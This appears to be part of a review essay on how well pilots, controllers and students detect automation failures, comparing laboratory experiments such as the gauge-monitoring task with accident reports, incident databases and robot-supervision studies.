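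Rein and colleagues' data include two results from Rovira and Parasuraman, who tested certified controllers with two different aids. One aid gave no false alarms but reported only two-thirds of conflicts. The controllers' average performance with it differed by only 0.07 standard deviations from their performance without it. This small difference could combine a gain on the conflicts the aid reported with a loss on those it missed. The other aid reported every conflict, but a quarter of its alerts were false. It improved performance by 0.49 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

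An aid that fails to warn of a conflict may also poorly represent the equipment controllers use. Rein and colleagues describe engineering tests of the FAA's conflict probe, which predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Engineers took recorded traffic from the Washington control centre and shifted the flights in time to create conflicts, because controllers had already resolved most of the real ones. In about 17,000 encounters, outright misses were so rare that the engineers counted late warnings as misses instead. Controllers complained mainly that the probe raised too many false or unhelpful alerts.

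A controller with this probe gets far more practice at dismissing unnecessary alerts than at finding conflicts the probe has missed. An experiment with a silent failure therefore tests the controller in a situation that hardly ever arises at work. The situation may be worth testing for that reason, but the detection rate from such an experiment is weak evidence of how well controllers handle the false and late alerts they get.

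### Following wrong advice

In 1992 Kathleen Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani had pilots in a simulator respond to signs of an engine fire, using either an electronic checklist or a paper one. The electronic checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine, and 75% of the pilots who used it shut down that engine, compared with 25% of those who used the paper checklist.

Of the pilots with no electronic recommendation to follow, 25% also made the error, so the situation must have been ambiguous. A reasonable estimate of the checklist's effect is therefore the difference of 50 percentage points, which is still large, rather than the full 75%.

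Following wrong advice is a commission error. A person who misses a silent gauge failure in MATB may not know that anything has happened, but the pilots with the checklist knew they had an engine problem and were working on it. They had to compare the recommendation with the instruments and decide which to believe, so looking at the gauges more often would not have been enough.

The workload also comes at a different time. In a MATB experiment, tracking occupies participants before and during the failure, which makes them less likely to see it. An engine fire adds work after the pilot has seen the warning. If being busy contributes to the commission error, it probably does so by making the pilot less likely to check the advice. Mosier and colleagues produced the error without a tracking task, so experimenters don't need one to study commission errors.

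Another set of simulated flights, from Los Angeles to San Francisco, used displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers programmed the alerting system to announce an engine fire, to test whether pilots would make errors with automated aids. The article suggests that people may follow a computer despite contradictory information because they think it is smarter than they are, or that a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may assume the computer has detected something he missed.

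The second explanation connects the two kinds of error. A pilot who has been attending to other work is less likely to notice a silent failure and has less reason to be confident when a message appears. Competing work could therefore contribute indirectly to commission errors by making the pilot less aware of the state of the flight. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary how busy pilots were before the wrong advice appeared.

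### Twelve pilots with three abstract tasks

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested 12 pilots on tasks that resemble the MATB's. They sat in the body of a converted crop-dusting aircraft with a large screen in front. Their experience ranged from just under 100 flight hours to 5,500 and averaged 1,183. Only one had flown professionally with fly-by-wire controls, in which a computer sits between the stick and the aircraft's control surfaces.

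The pilots followed a path drawn on the screen as a highway in the sky. They also watched five lights and four gauges and pressed a key when one went wrong, which happened twice a minute on average. Their third task was to find cubes, spheres and pyramids on the ground below and destroy each with the right weapon. They always tracked and monitored by hand, but the targeting was sometimes automated. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot released the weapon. With full automation, the computer also released the weapon.

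Pilots responded to nearly every light and gauge, whatever the computer was doing. Their profession may not be the reason. Students in the 1992 MATB calibration also detected nearly all gauge malfunctions when monitoring manually, and they had only 10 seconds for each. In Hancock's simulator, a deviation lasted until the pilot responded or the next one began, which gave the pilot about 30 seconds on average.

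Response times were more sensitive. Pilots took 3.28 seconds to respond to the lights and gauges when targeting was partly automatic and 3.81 seconds when it was fully automatic, but they tracked more accurately with full automation. Hancock suggests that when the computer could fire by itself, pilots kept their eyes near the middle of the screen to check what it was doing, and so were slower to notice changes in the lights and gauges at the upper left.

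Hancock made the automation choose the wrong weapon for the last target of each automated trial. Before the fully automated trial, he told pilots that they would have to say how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly. Almost all gave the right answer, and he mentions only one lapse. One error among 12 pilots is compatible with a true error rate from near zero to 38%. The pilots also knew in advance what to watch, much as MATB participants would if they were told to count the gauge failures.

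Several features of this experiment made complacency unlikely. Pilots practised until they were satisfied with their performance, and the automated trials lasted only six minutes each, much less than complacency took to appear in the 1993 student experiments. The pilots also reported no difference in workload between manual and automated trials. Hancock suspects the pilots found the conditions easy, although students had found earlier versions much more demanding.

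He found fewer effects of automation than earlier studies with undergraduates, and he warns that some of what researchers believe may describe temporary effects in people who aren't professionals. That warning is fair for response times and workload ratings, but less convincing for missed automation failures. His experiment had no students to compare with the pilots, and scores were so close to perfect that neither automation nor the pilots' experience could have measurably improved them. The experiment does show that a tracking task and two other jobs don't necessarily overwhelm a practised pilot, who may still have time to monitor the automation.

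### Where airline pilots look, and what they think about

A full-mission simulator copies an entire flight deck and lets pilots fly a complete trip. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens used one to study 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots. The pilots flew for about an hour while the researchers recorded their eye movements and introduced difficulties with the automation. Pilots of such aircraft must supervise the autopilot's *mode*, the rule it is following, such as holding an altitude or descending at a set speed. Small labels on the display show the mode.

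The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the labels. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and failed to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Sometimes they looked at a label but didn't work out what it meant for the aircraft. Sarter and colleagues attributed the problem partly to displays that made the automation's behaviour hard to see, and partly to gaps in pilots' knowledge of the automation.

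Both ways of missing a MATB failure therefore also occur among airline pilots using realistic equipment. But pilots are also trained to look at speed and altitude first, and a good scan of the flight instruments will often reveal the effects of an unexpected mode, which gives them a second chance to notice the problem that MATB operators don't have.

In *Thoughts in Flight* (2014), Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler examined what pilots do with the attention that automation frees. They had 18 airline pilots fly a 747-400 simulator with more or less automation, and interrupted them to ask what they were thinking about. With more automation, the pilots evidently put some of the freed attention to useful work. Thoughts about the immediate task fell from 50% of answers to 27%, while thoughts about the flight in general, such as planning ahead, rose from 29% to 56%.

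When a flight was going to plan, 21% of pilots' reported thoughts had nothing to do with it, compared with 7% when things were going badly. Casner and Schooler did not find that such thoughts went with poorer performance, but their experiment does show that a quiet flight leaves pilots free to think about other things. A continuous tracking task makes this mind-wandering harder to observe, and an experimenter who adds tracking to keep participants busy may remove one of the causes of misses.

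In a later study, *Vigilance Impossible* (2015), Casner and Schooler watched airline pilots carry out routine monitoring. In laboratory tasks where people stare at a display, monitoring usually declines steadily with time, but the pilots' monitoring did not. Other duties kept interrupting them, and they missed things after the interruptions. When nothing interrupted them, their minds often wandered. They tended to let this happen when it would do little harm, but when no such moments came, their minds wandered anyway and they also missed things.

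Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing competing work from the job itself, which came in bursts. An interruption takes the pilot away from monitoring for a while, and the pilot then has to remember to go back. Tracking never ends, so the participant has to keep leaving it to check the gauges. Both can produce misses, but a loading task that arrived unpredictably and then finished would imitate these pilots' work better than tracking a circle that drifts throughout the session.

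Experienced airline pilots may also have developed strategies against automation complacency, as Bhana (2010) argues in *Trust but Verify*. If so, MATB experiments will miss any strategies that can't be used on its four windows of unrelated tasks. For example, a pilot who guards against error by asking a colleague to confirm each mode change has nobody to ask in these experiments.

### What professionals' results add to the students'

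Galster and Parasuraman's pilots, Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers and the MATB students all had other work to do, and all were worse at finding a problem that automation had missed than when they looked for such problems themselves. The equipment and the people differed so much that peculiarities of the joystick or of undergraduates can't easily explain the shared result. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, although Parasuraman took part in all of this research and an independent replication with professionals would strengthen it.

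The agreement is not evidence of the size of the effect. Detection rates on the MATB depend on its time limit, displays and instructions, none of which has an obvious equivalent on a controller's radar. Even identical rates for students and controllers would not show that the students' figure applied to controllers, because different combinations of task difficulty and experience could produce the same number.

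The studies of professionals changed the automation while the rest of the job stayed much the same. They show that automation can impair detection in busy professionals, but they do not establish that competing work caused the impairment. The claim that the same professionals would have caught the failures with nothing else to do still depends mainly on the student experiments.

Simulators can't reproduce the consequences of an error. A pilot who shuts down the wrong engine may take the exercise very seriously and feel embarrassed, but nobody will be hurt. Pilots also have reason to expect trouble in a simulator, because airlines use simulators to train and test them on emergencies. A pilot who has practised engine failures in a simulator every few months for years may watch the engines more carefully there than on an ordinary flight.

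Making failures realistically rare would take an impractical amount of simulator time. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 flight hours, researchers running four-hour sessions would need an average of 250 sessions to observe it once, and 5,000 to observe it 20 times. Researchers therefore have to schedule the fault. A pilot who meets it in a one-hour session encounters it at 1,000 times the operational rate, no matter how realistic the cockpit is.

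## What records of real operations show

Faults in ordinary airline service are not planned, so crews meet them with the expectations they have formed in normal flying. Investigators can often use flight recorders, cockpit recordings and interviews to work out what the automation did and what the crew were doing. Their reports clearly show that professionals sometimes miss serious problems while busy with something else, but it is much harder to establish how often this happens.

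### Eastern 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 was approaching Miami when the green light that should have confirmed the nose wheel was down and locked failed to come on. The crew broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the Everglades while they looked into the problem. The captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. Six minutes later the aircraft hit the ground, killing 101 of the 176 people on board.

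According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973), the autopilot could hold a chosen altitude, but a push of 15 or 20 pounds on the control wheel cancelled the altitude hold. The autopilot then stayed on and held only the angle of the nose. No warning came on, but one light went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared from a panel. The NTSB thought the captain might have leaned on the wheel as he turned to send the second officer below to look at the nose wheel. Later, one or both pilots reduced engine power, probably on purpose because the aircraft was flying too fast, and the aircraft began to descend.

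A half-second chime sounded when the aircraft was 250 feet too low. Nobody mentioned it or corrected the descent. The captain and first officer were discussing how to refit the light's cover, which had jammed. A controller saw an altitude of 900 feet on the radar and asked how things were coming along, but did not mention the altitude because the display sometimes briefly showed false readings. The first officer noticed something was wrong seven seconds before impact.

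The chime sounded 94 seconds before impact, so a pilot who read the altimeter only once every 90 seconds would still have had a chance to see the descent. A gauge failure in the MATB lasts 10 seconds, so a participant can miss it by looking away briefly. The crew of Eastern 401 had either stopped checking their altitude or looked at it without taking it in. If the NTSB was right about the power reductions, at least one pilot was still reading the airspeed.

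The crew could have left the light for later. The aircraft had left New York with 85,000 pounds of fuel for a flight planned to use 42,000, and was flying at an altitude the crew considered safe. In the MATB, by contrast, the tracking circle drifts away as soon as the participant neglects it. The NTSB also found that the captain had not made sure one pilot was watching the instruments, a precaution that a participant working alone can't take.

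This was also not an automation failure in the sense used in the gauge experiments, because the autopilot responded to a push on the wheel as its designers intended. The NTSB found nothing wrong with the aircraft except two burned-out bulbs. The crew did not know how little force on the wheel would change the aircraft's attitude in this mode, partly because the airline's procedures kept pilots from flying in it. The captain was an expert pilot with 29,700 flight hours, but he had fairly little experience with this automation, since only 280 of those hours were in the L-1011.

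### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet from Taipei to Los Angeles when its right outer engine stopped responding to the throttle. About a minute and a half later, the engine quit. More thrust on the left makes an aircraft turn and roll to the right, which a pilot would correct mainly with the rudder. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) explains that the autopilot could not use the rudder. Instead, it kept turning the control wheel further left until it reached the limit of the correction it could make.

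While this worked, the aircraft seemed to be flying almost normally. Its heading changed by only about 4 degrees in nearly three minutes, and the attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, registered little or no bank. But the airspeed was falling, and the captain concentrated on that. By the time he took the autopilot out of its speed-control mode to start a descent, the aircraft was rolling through 20 degrees to the right. When he disconnected the autopilot about 20 seconds later, the roll had passed 45 degrees. The aircraft fell to 9,500 feet before he regained control, and two of the 274 people on board suffered serious injuries.

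A person can look very near the relevant instrument and still not read it. The captain missed the roll although the attitude indicator was right beside the airspeed indicator, and laboratory participants missed gauge failures even when experimenters moved the gauges to the middle of the screen or laid them over the tracking display.

For the first few minutes, though, a better scan of the flight instruments would have shown the captain little except the falling airspeed. The clearest sign of trouble was the position of the control wheel, which was not part of his usual scan. A MATB participant who looks at a displaced pointer can always see the displacement, so the gauge task can't reproduce a problem that automation conceals by compensating for it.

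The NTSB believed that a captain flying by hand would have noticed the growing force needed to keep the wings level. This complicates the comparison with experiments that add tracking, in which manual work takes attention away from the automation because participants control one thing by hand while supervising another. On the 747, taking over the autopilot's function would have given the captain better information about that function.

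The crew had been airborne for nearly ten hours, and it was 2:14 in the morning in Taipei. The NTSB considered whether monotony, boredom or fatigue had impaired the captain and decided that the evidence did not support this, since he had been alert to the engine problem as it developed. That isn't conclusive, because a tired person may respond to an obvious problem and still fail to look for others. But the captain had plenty to do by then, so the accident is poor evidence that boredom caused the miss.

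The same engine had also lost thrust on flights on 15 and 18 February, and those crews dealt with it and continued to their destinations. Three crews therefore met a similar fault within five days, and one lost control. Without the accident, people outside the airline would have had little reason to look up the other two flights. Accident reports cover the crews who missed something important and leave out most of those who noticed it in time, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

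Citing this accident to confirm laboratory findings is also partly circular. When the NTSB argued that people make poor monitors, it drew on research that included experiments on how people detect failures in systems they monitor. Its explanation of the captain's behaviour depends partly on that research, though its account of the recorded events does not.

### What crews were doing when they missed something

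Incident reports cover many more flights than accident investigations. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects them from flight crews and air traffic controllers, and MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* describes it as voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. Mosier, Skitka and Korte analysed ASRS reports in 1994. Among the incidents in which they suspected overreliance on automation, 77% probably involved a failure of vigilance, and most of these incidents happened in cruise.

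The 77% is a share of the incidents that analysts already suspected of involving overreliance on automation, not of all flights or even all automation incidents. It may be high partly because a crew's failure to monitor the automation is one of the main reasons to suspect overreliance.

The share of incidents that happen in cruise also has to be compared with the share of flying time spent there. If cruise takes up 80% of flying time, then 80% of incidents will happen in cruise even when every hour of flight is equally risky. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that operators miss things only when they are overloaded, because cruise is usually the quietest part of a flight. The phase of flight alone is not enough to tell whether the crew were bored or reprogramming the route.

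Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt analysed 107 ASRS reports in which crews neglected one task while attending to another. Some of the reports involved hand-flown flights or taxiing. In 69% of the cases, the neglected task was monitoring, either of the aircraft's status and position or of the pilot who was flying or taxiing.

Communication was the most common distraction, usually a discussion between the pilots or with a flight attendant. It appeared in 68 of the 107 reports. Head-down work, such as paperwork or programming the flight management computer, appeared in 22 reports, dealing with an abnormal situation in 19, and searching for other aircraft in 11. These counts add up to 120, so some crews must have been doing more than one of these things.

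Conversation features prominently in the reports, even though it doesn't require a pilot to look away from the instruments. This is evidence against the idea that competing work causes misses only by occupying the eyes. Dismukes and colleagues explain that a person who is talking has to interpret what someone else has said, prepare an answer and remember it until there is a chance to speak. An experienced pilot, however, can fly a familiar aircraft by hand largely automatically. If they are right, the amount of thought a student needs to control a joystick may be closer to what a pilot needs for conversation than for flying.

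In one of their examples, a newly hired copilot on his first airline flight after training was flying a descent into Los Angeles by hand while the captain talked to him about the arrival. The copilot didn't level off at 12,000 feet, even when the captain told him to, and the aircraft went 400 feet too low. The captain had not noticed that the speed brakes were out, which slowed the recovery. A pilot hand-flying his first airline flight is fairly similar to a student doing a tracking task in an experiment. The captain's lapse is harder to reproduce with a joystick task, because talking distracted him.

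The counts are not a reliable measure of how common each distraction is. Dismukes and colleagues warn that pilots may be more willing to report an error that air traffic control could see, such as flying at the wrong altitude, than a missed checklist item that nobody outside the cockpit would know about. Suppose pilots make 1,000 errors of each kind and report 20% of the altitude errors but only 2% of the checklist errors. The database would then hold 200 reports of altitude errors and 20 of checklist errors, so altitude errors would make up 91% of the reports but only half of the errors.

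Crews also can't report what they never noticed, such as automation that drifts off course and returns before anyone looks. Even a complete count of misses wouldn't give a miss rate without a count of the problems crews caught.

### How much pilots check, and whether two pilots check more

A survey can at least include pilots who haven't had an incident. Bhana, writing in AeroSafety World (2010), asked about 275 pilots at one US airline how often they deliberately made various checks. Most said they checked often. For example, 76% said they checked the automation's mode at least 86% of the time when starting a climb, levelling off or making a similar change.

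The pilots were much less consistent about checking the mode after an interruption such as a cabin problem or a toilet break. Only 20% said they nearly always checked it afterwards, and 13% said they did so no more than 15% of the time. When they had to reprogram the flight computer under high workload, 36% reported fixating on it at least 46% of the time.

Bhana attributes the difference to the airline's manual, which emphasised checking modes during all phases of flight but had very little about checking them after an interruption. The pilots may have checked modes as the manual emphasised, or they may have remembered the rule and reported that. There is some reason to doubt that they did the checks, because 747-400 pilots in the simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active. Bhana calculates a margin of error of 5.8 percentage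 points, which allows for chance in who answered but not for pilots overstating how careful they are.

The answers about interruptions are more believable because they are less flattering. They also fit Casner and Schooler's observation that airline pilots who were monitoring missed things after interruptions.

A second pilot gives airline crews a further safeguard that participants in MATB experiments lack. How much this helps depends on whether the two pilots look at different things. If each independently misses 20% of problems, both will miss only 4%, but they may both miss close to 20% if they always look at the same instruments at the same time.

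Jarvis recorded the eye movements of both pilots in Boeing 737 crews flying a simulator. When the autopilot was on, the pilot flying looked less at the attitude indicator and more at the navigation display. The monitoring pilot made the same shift, and so tended not to make up for the other's reduced attention to the attitude indicator. A simulator study can't show how often this happens on airline flights, but it helps explain how two or three people can miss the same descent.

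The second pilot can be busy too. In 35 of the incidents that Dismukes and colleagues analysed, the pilot who was not flying reported being too busy with other duties to catch the other pilot's error in time. They also cite an NTSB review which found that failure to monitor or challenge the pilot flying contributed to 31 of 37 airline accidents attributed primarily to crew error. We can't tell from these counts how often monitoring works, because a flight on which one pilot corrects the other usually produces no report.

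So a laboratory rate for one person shouldn't be used as the rate for a crew, either squared or unchanged. To estimate the crew's rate, an experimenter would have to test pairs and give both people work that sometimes draws them to the same problem.

### The dispute over "complacency"

Investigators and journalists often explain cases like these by saying that the crew became complacent. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker and his colleagues object that the word names an outcome without explaining it. People infer that the crew were complacent from their failure to notice the descent, then use complacency to explain that failure. The explanation is circular, and no evidence from the flight could prove it wrong.

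One definition that Bhana quotes, from a NASA safety bulletin, describes complacency as self-satisfaction "often coupled with unawareness of impending trouble". An investigator can identify impending trouble only after the trouble has occurred. If two crews watched their instruments in the same way, only the crew whose flight went wrong would seem to meet the definition.

A more useful explanation of Eastern 401 would mention that the control wheel cancelled altitude hold without a warning, that the pilots were unfamiliar with that mode, that the crew was working on the light, and that the captain did not assign anyone to watch the instruments. An airline or manufacturer can change each of these, but not by telling pilots to be less complacent.

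Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure complacency and related concepts separately from the outcome and use them to make predictions. This defence works well for controlled experiments. In the gauge experiments, researchers can compare the same kind of failure with and without automation, so a lower detection rate with automation is a finding and not another name for a miss. They can also record whether people look at the gauges less. Their prediction that people would supervise automation worse when its reliability was constant than when it varied could have turned out wrong.

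An accident investigator has no such comparison, because nobody can rerun Eastern 401 with the same crew and no autopilot to see whether they would have noticed the descent. The objection therefore has more force against accident reports than against experiments, where the reply is strongest. It is a mistake to treat the effect measured in the laboratory as the diagnosis of an accident merely because both are called "complacency".

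The term "over-reliance" in the China Airlines report carries a similar risk, but there the NTSB had a standard that did not depend on the outcome. The captain's training manual recommended trimming the rudder and disconnecting the autopilot after an engine failure, and he left the autopilot on for 3 minutes and 40 seconds. This departure from recommended practice doesn't establish why he left it on. He may have trusted the autopilot too much, or he may have been too absorbed in the airspeed to think about it.

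### The gauge task and the flight deck

Records of real operations describe the conditions in which crews miss things better than they measure how often this happens. The table compares those conditions with those in the gauge experiments with tracking and fuel management.

| | Gauge experiments | Airline flight deck |
|---|---|---|
| Failure frequency | Two to seven per 10 minutes, or one per session | Craig's estimate for real monitoring work is one critical signal in about two weeks |
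| Content of the competing task | Holding a circle on target and managing fuel | Talking, programming, paperwork, looking for traffic, finding faults |
| Freedom to postpone it | A few seconds for tracking, somewhat longer for fuel | Often minutes or more, but some calls and faults are urgent |
| Alarms | None when the automation fails | Many, though a busy crew may not hear one and a gradual change may not trigger one |
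| Second crew member | None | At least one, who may be busy with the same problem |
| Consequences of a miss | The pointer returns to normal | Anything from nothing to a fatal accident |
| Length of watch | Usually up to about two hours in total | Often several hours, with breaks on the longest flights |

An airline pilot who flies 700 hours a year spends about 27 hours in the air every two weeks, so Craig's estimate of one critical signal every two weeks amounts to one in about 27 hours of flying. With the more reliable automation in the 1993 experiments, a participant met a failure every five minutes, which would be about 320 failures in 27 hours. The gap may be even larger for serious failures, since a critical signal need not mean that equipment has failed.

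Frequent failures and short sessions should help laboratory participants stay alert, but the lack of alarms, colleagues and serious consequences should make them miss more failures. Estimating the net effect would require knowing the size of each effect, which the operational records don't provide.

### Steady work and work in bursts

Tracking also differs from the crew's work during automated cruise, when the autopilot does the tracking and the crew's other tasks, such as a radio call, a change of route or a fault, arrive in bursts with quieter stretches between them. Head-down work can also be hard to interrupt. Dismukes and colleagues point out that someone programming a route can't easily stop halfway without losing their place.

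An experimenter could adjust a tracking task until it took up as much attention per hour as this work does, but that would match only the amount of load, not its timing. Suppose two people each look at an automated display 30 times in 10 minutes. One is tracking and looks every 20 seconds. The other spends five minutes programming without looking at the display, then has five free minutes and looks every 10 seconds. Suppose also that both recognise any failure they look at.

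If *L* is the number of seconds that a failure lasts, and failures begin at random times, the person tracking detects *L*/20 of them, up to 100%. The person programming has one gap of 310 seconds between looks and 29 gaps of 10 seconds. For failures that last between 10 and 310 seconds, that person detects

$$P = \frac{290 + L}{600}$$

| How long the failure lasts | Detected while tracking | Detected with work in bursts |
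|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 50% | 50% |
| 20 seconds | 100% | 52% |
| 1 minute | 100% | 58% |
| 2 minutes | 100% | 68% |

The person tracking and the person programming get the same score on the 10-second failures in the gauge experiments. But the person tracking would never miss a failure that lasts a minute, while the person programming would miss 42% of them. An experimenter who tested only 10-second failures might therefore wrongly conclude that tracking is a good substitute for programming. Many problems at work last longer than 10 seconds. For these, a task that allows regular glances could make operators look safer than they are, even if it produces plenty of misses in the laboratory.

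The example is artificial, because a pilot may glance up while programming, and a person with five free minutes may daydream instead of checking every 10 seconds. But it does resemble Eastern 401 in that the crew left the altimeter unattended, or at least unread, for more than a minute and a half, rather than being slightly late with each look.

Continuous tracking is a better model of hand-flying an approach than of the long cruise, when most of the suspected overreliance incidents occurred.

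A demanding tracking task also cannot reproduce boredom. Neither accident provides strong evidence that boredom caused the misses, since both crews were working on a fault. But the China Airlines crew had spent nearly all of the flight until then monitoring automation that needed little from them, and then had to switch quickly to a difficult problem. A participant who uses a joystick throughout the session never has to make that switch.

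## Experiments with robots, vehicles and decision aids

Researchers who study robots and cars also need supervisors to make enough mistakes to study. Besides continuous tracking, they have used short bursts of tracking, sounds that people must respond to, a machine that is wrong almost half the time, and a long, dull drive. The choice of method affects which mistakes people can make.

### Five seconds of tracking beside a robot

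Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had 11 college students supervise a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. The students watched the robot on one screen and used a mouse to keep the cursor inside a moving ball on an adjacent screen. When the robot set out to collect an object by itself, a student could let it carry on or interrupt it and collect the object with a joystick.

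The tracking ended once the cursor had spent a total of 5 seconds inside the ball. A student's score was 5 seconds divided by the time taken, and students were told to score at least 75%, which meant finishing within 6.7 seconds. A student could therefore look away from the ball for a second or two and still meet the target. Once the tracking was finished, nothing else competed with the robot for the student's attention until the next trial, whereas participants using the MATB never get such a break from tracking.

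The robot succeeded on 96% of its attempts when its path to the object was clear and on 75% when something blocked the direct path. Students who let the robot continue earned 3 points if it succeeded and lost 4 if it failed, while those who interrupted it scored 0. Reaching 75% on the tracking task earned another 0.5 points with the faster ball, or 0.25 with the slower one. Students who interrupted the robot always fell short of 75% on the tracking task, so they didn't earn those points either.

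These numbers determine whether the robot is worth watching. The relevant comparison is between a student who always trusts the robot and earns the faster ball's bonus, and one who gives up the bonus to watch the robot, foresees every failure and interrupts only when the robot is about to fail.

| Path to the object | Average points for trusting the robot and tracking | Average points for watching perfectly without the bonus |
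|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3.22 | 2.88 |
| Blocked | 1.75 | 2.25 |

When the path is clear, even a student who supervises perfectly scores lower than one who ignores the robot. When it is blocked, watching the robot raises the score only if the student can foresee more than half of the failures. Watching would never raise the score if the tracking bonus were 1.5 points instead of 0.5, while perfect watching would raise it on both kinds of trial if the penalty for a failure were 40 points instead of 4. An experimenter can therefore change which task a sensible participant neglects by changing only the scoring.

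It is less clear that the points guided these students, who received a flat $15 for the hour-long session. Mangalindan and Srivastava used the points mainly to work out when the robot should ask for help. The instruction to reach 75% may have mattered more to the students, because it gave them a definite standard for tracking, while they had none for catching the robot's failures.

The students interrupted the robot at a rate of 0.095. In an earlier study by the same laboratory, which had no tracking task, the rate was 0.173. Mangalindan and Srivastava suggest that dividing attention between two tasks may explain the difference. That is plausible, but other differences between the studies could have contributed.

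Fewer interruptions don't necessarily mean worse supervision either, because interrupting a robot that would have succeeded is also a mistake. With these success rates, the robot would fail on about 13% of its own attempts. If the interruption rate counts attempts, students who interrupted 9.5% of them must have missed some failures, but a supervisor who interrupted 17% would have stopped the robot unnecessarily at least sometimes. The interruption rate combines these two kinds of error, which a detection rate would separate.

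In the model that Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted to the students' choices, better tracking goes with more reliance on the robot. The model uses a student's trust in the robot, on a scale of about 0 to 10, and tracking score on the previous trial to predict whether the student will let the robot continue. For a blocked object and a trust level of 7, the predicted chance of letting the robot continue is 67% after a tracking score of about 50% and 91% after a score of about 90%. The data can't show that tracking caused this difference, because a student who had just seen the robot fail might both watch it more closely and track less well.

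Sometimes the robot stopped and asked for help, and the student could finish tracking before taking over. In a second experiment with five participants, the robot asked for help with blocked objects when it estimated that the person's trust or tracking performance was low. Participants interrupted it 16 times, compared with 23 times when it never asked. Some of that reduction occurred because a robot that asks for help makes fewer attempts that can be interrupted. Still, a request for help means the supervisor doesn't have to notice the problem, which is the part of the job that tracking makes harder.

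### Monitoring as the added task

*Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reverses the arrangement by making moving rocks with a robot arm the main task and monitoring the added load. Sixteen participants aged 21 to 29 wore virtual-reality headsets and moved three rocks at a time from a simulated lunar surface to a platform. In one version, they steered the arm with a joystick throughout. In the other, they looked at a rock or a place on the platform and pressed a button to confirm it, and the robot did the rest.

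Some trials had no monitoring. In others, participants heard a sound every 8 to 15 seconds, which was either a routine connection test or a warning of high temperature or low oxygen. They acknowledged the test with either of two buttons, and each warning had its own button. He and colleagues measured how much the sounds slowed the work with the rocks.

| Target area and type of sound | Slowing with the joystick | Slowing when the robot moved the arm |
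|---|---|---|
| Whole platform, routine test | 12.1% | 1.7% |
| Whole platform, warning | 20.2% | 7.1% |
| Small square, routine test | 11.9% | 1.0% |
| Small square, warning | 2.7% | 1.2% |

None of the four differences is statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, but together they suggest that monitoring interfered more with manual control. The proportional increase in time was about 8% larger with the joystick (95% confidence interval 1% to 15%). Warnings slowed precise joystick work less than routine tests did, which is hard to explain and may be due to chance.

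With the extra load, participants moved rocks more slowly, but they answered the sounds about as accurately as they did without it, and with no reliable difference in response speed. In the gauge experiments, by contrast, participants who were busy with a joystick missed failures, probably in part because no sound signaled them. The lunar sounds were also frequent, at about five a minute, so participants had little time to forget about them. An oxygen alarm that sounded once in a month-long mission would be a different test, though still easier to notice than a silent fault.

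The comparison of accuracy is also rather weak. Three rocks took about 143 seconds with the joystick and 55 seconds with the robot, so a participant would have heard roughly 12 sounds when using the joystick and 5 when using the robot. With so few sounds, a modest difference in missed alerts could have gone undetected.

The experiment shows that automating a manual task can leave people freer to do something else, but not how well they supervised the automation. Participants put 87.5% of rocks inside the small square when the robot moved the arm, compared with 93.8% by joystick, and He and colleagues did not test whether participants noticed that a placement was going wrong. Eye tracking showed that with the robot in control, participants spent 8% of their viewing time on the end of the arm instead of 32%, and 39% on the platform instead of 20%. They mostly stopped following the movement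 and looked more at where the rock would end up. That could be an efficient way to supervise if a bad placement can still be corrected, but a poor one if the arm might hit something on the way.

### A simulator that waits for an answer

In *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022) gave participants no added task and made the automation fail very often. They analysed data from 18 people new to the task. Each participant watched a simulated aircraft fly towards an obstacle, with five other obstacles nearby. The simulator announced in red whether it would turn left or right, and the participant judged whether that choice would avoid all the obstacles. The simulator chose the wrong direction 40% of the time.

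The simulation froze as soon as the choice appeared and stayed frozen until the participant answered. After one second, a circle around the aircraft turned green and the participant could click "Correct" or "Error". The aircraft then made the announced turn, whatever the participant had answered, and a message reported whether it had succeeded.

Somon and colleagues needed these features because they were recording electrical activity from the scalp. The response to a single event is small compared with the brain's other activity, so researchers average many responses to make it visible. Each participant judged 300 choices over two sessions, 120 of which were wrong. If only 1% had been wrong, there would have been three errors to average. Random noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of recordings, so an average of three is more than six times as noisy as an average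 of 120. Collecting 120 errors at a 1% error rate would have taken about 100 hours per participant.

The freeze also helped with the recording because it gave everyone the same information when they made their judgement. The one-second delay separated the brain's response to an error from the activity involved in clicking the mouse.

But the freeze removes most of what makes supervision difficult. The display showed participants when the simulator had made a choice, so they did not have to notice it themselves. The simulation then stayed paused until they answered, so they could not miss an error by looking away at the wrong moment. They also had unlimited time to think, with no equivalent of the MATB's 10-second limit.

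Participants judged 97.6% of the choices correctly. This figure includes correct choices they accepted as well as errors they caught, but even if every wrong judgement had been a missed error, they would have caught about 94% of the errors. Accuracy was no lower at the end of a session than at the beginning, although average boredom rose from 4.1 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale and participants became much sleepier. Somon and colleagues acknowledge that the freezing and the high error rate made the task less realistic. They suggest that unlimited time may explain why harder arrangements of obstacles did not reduce accuracy.

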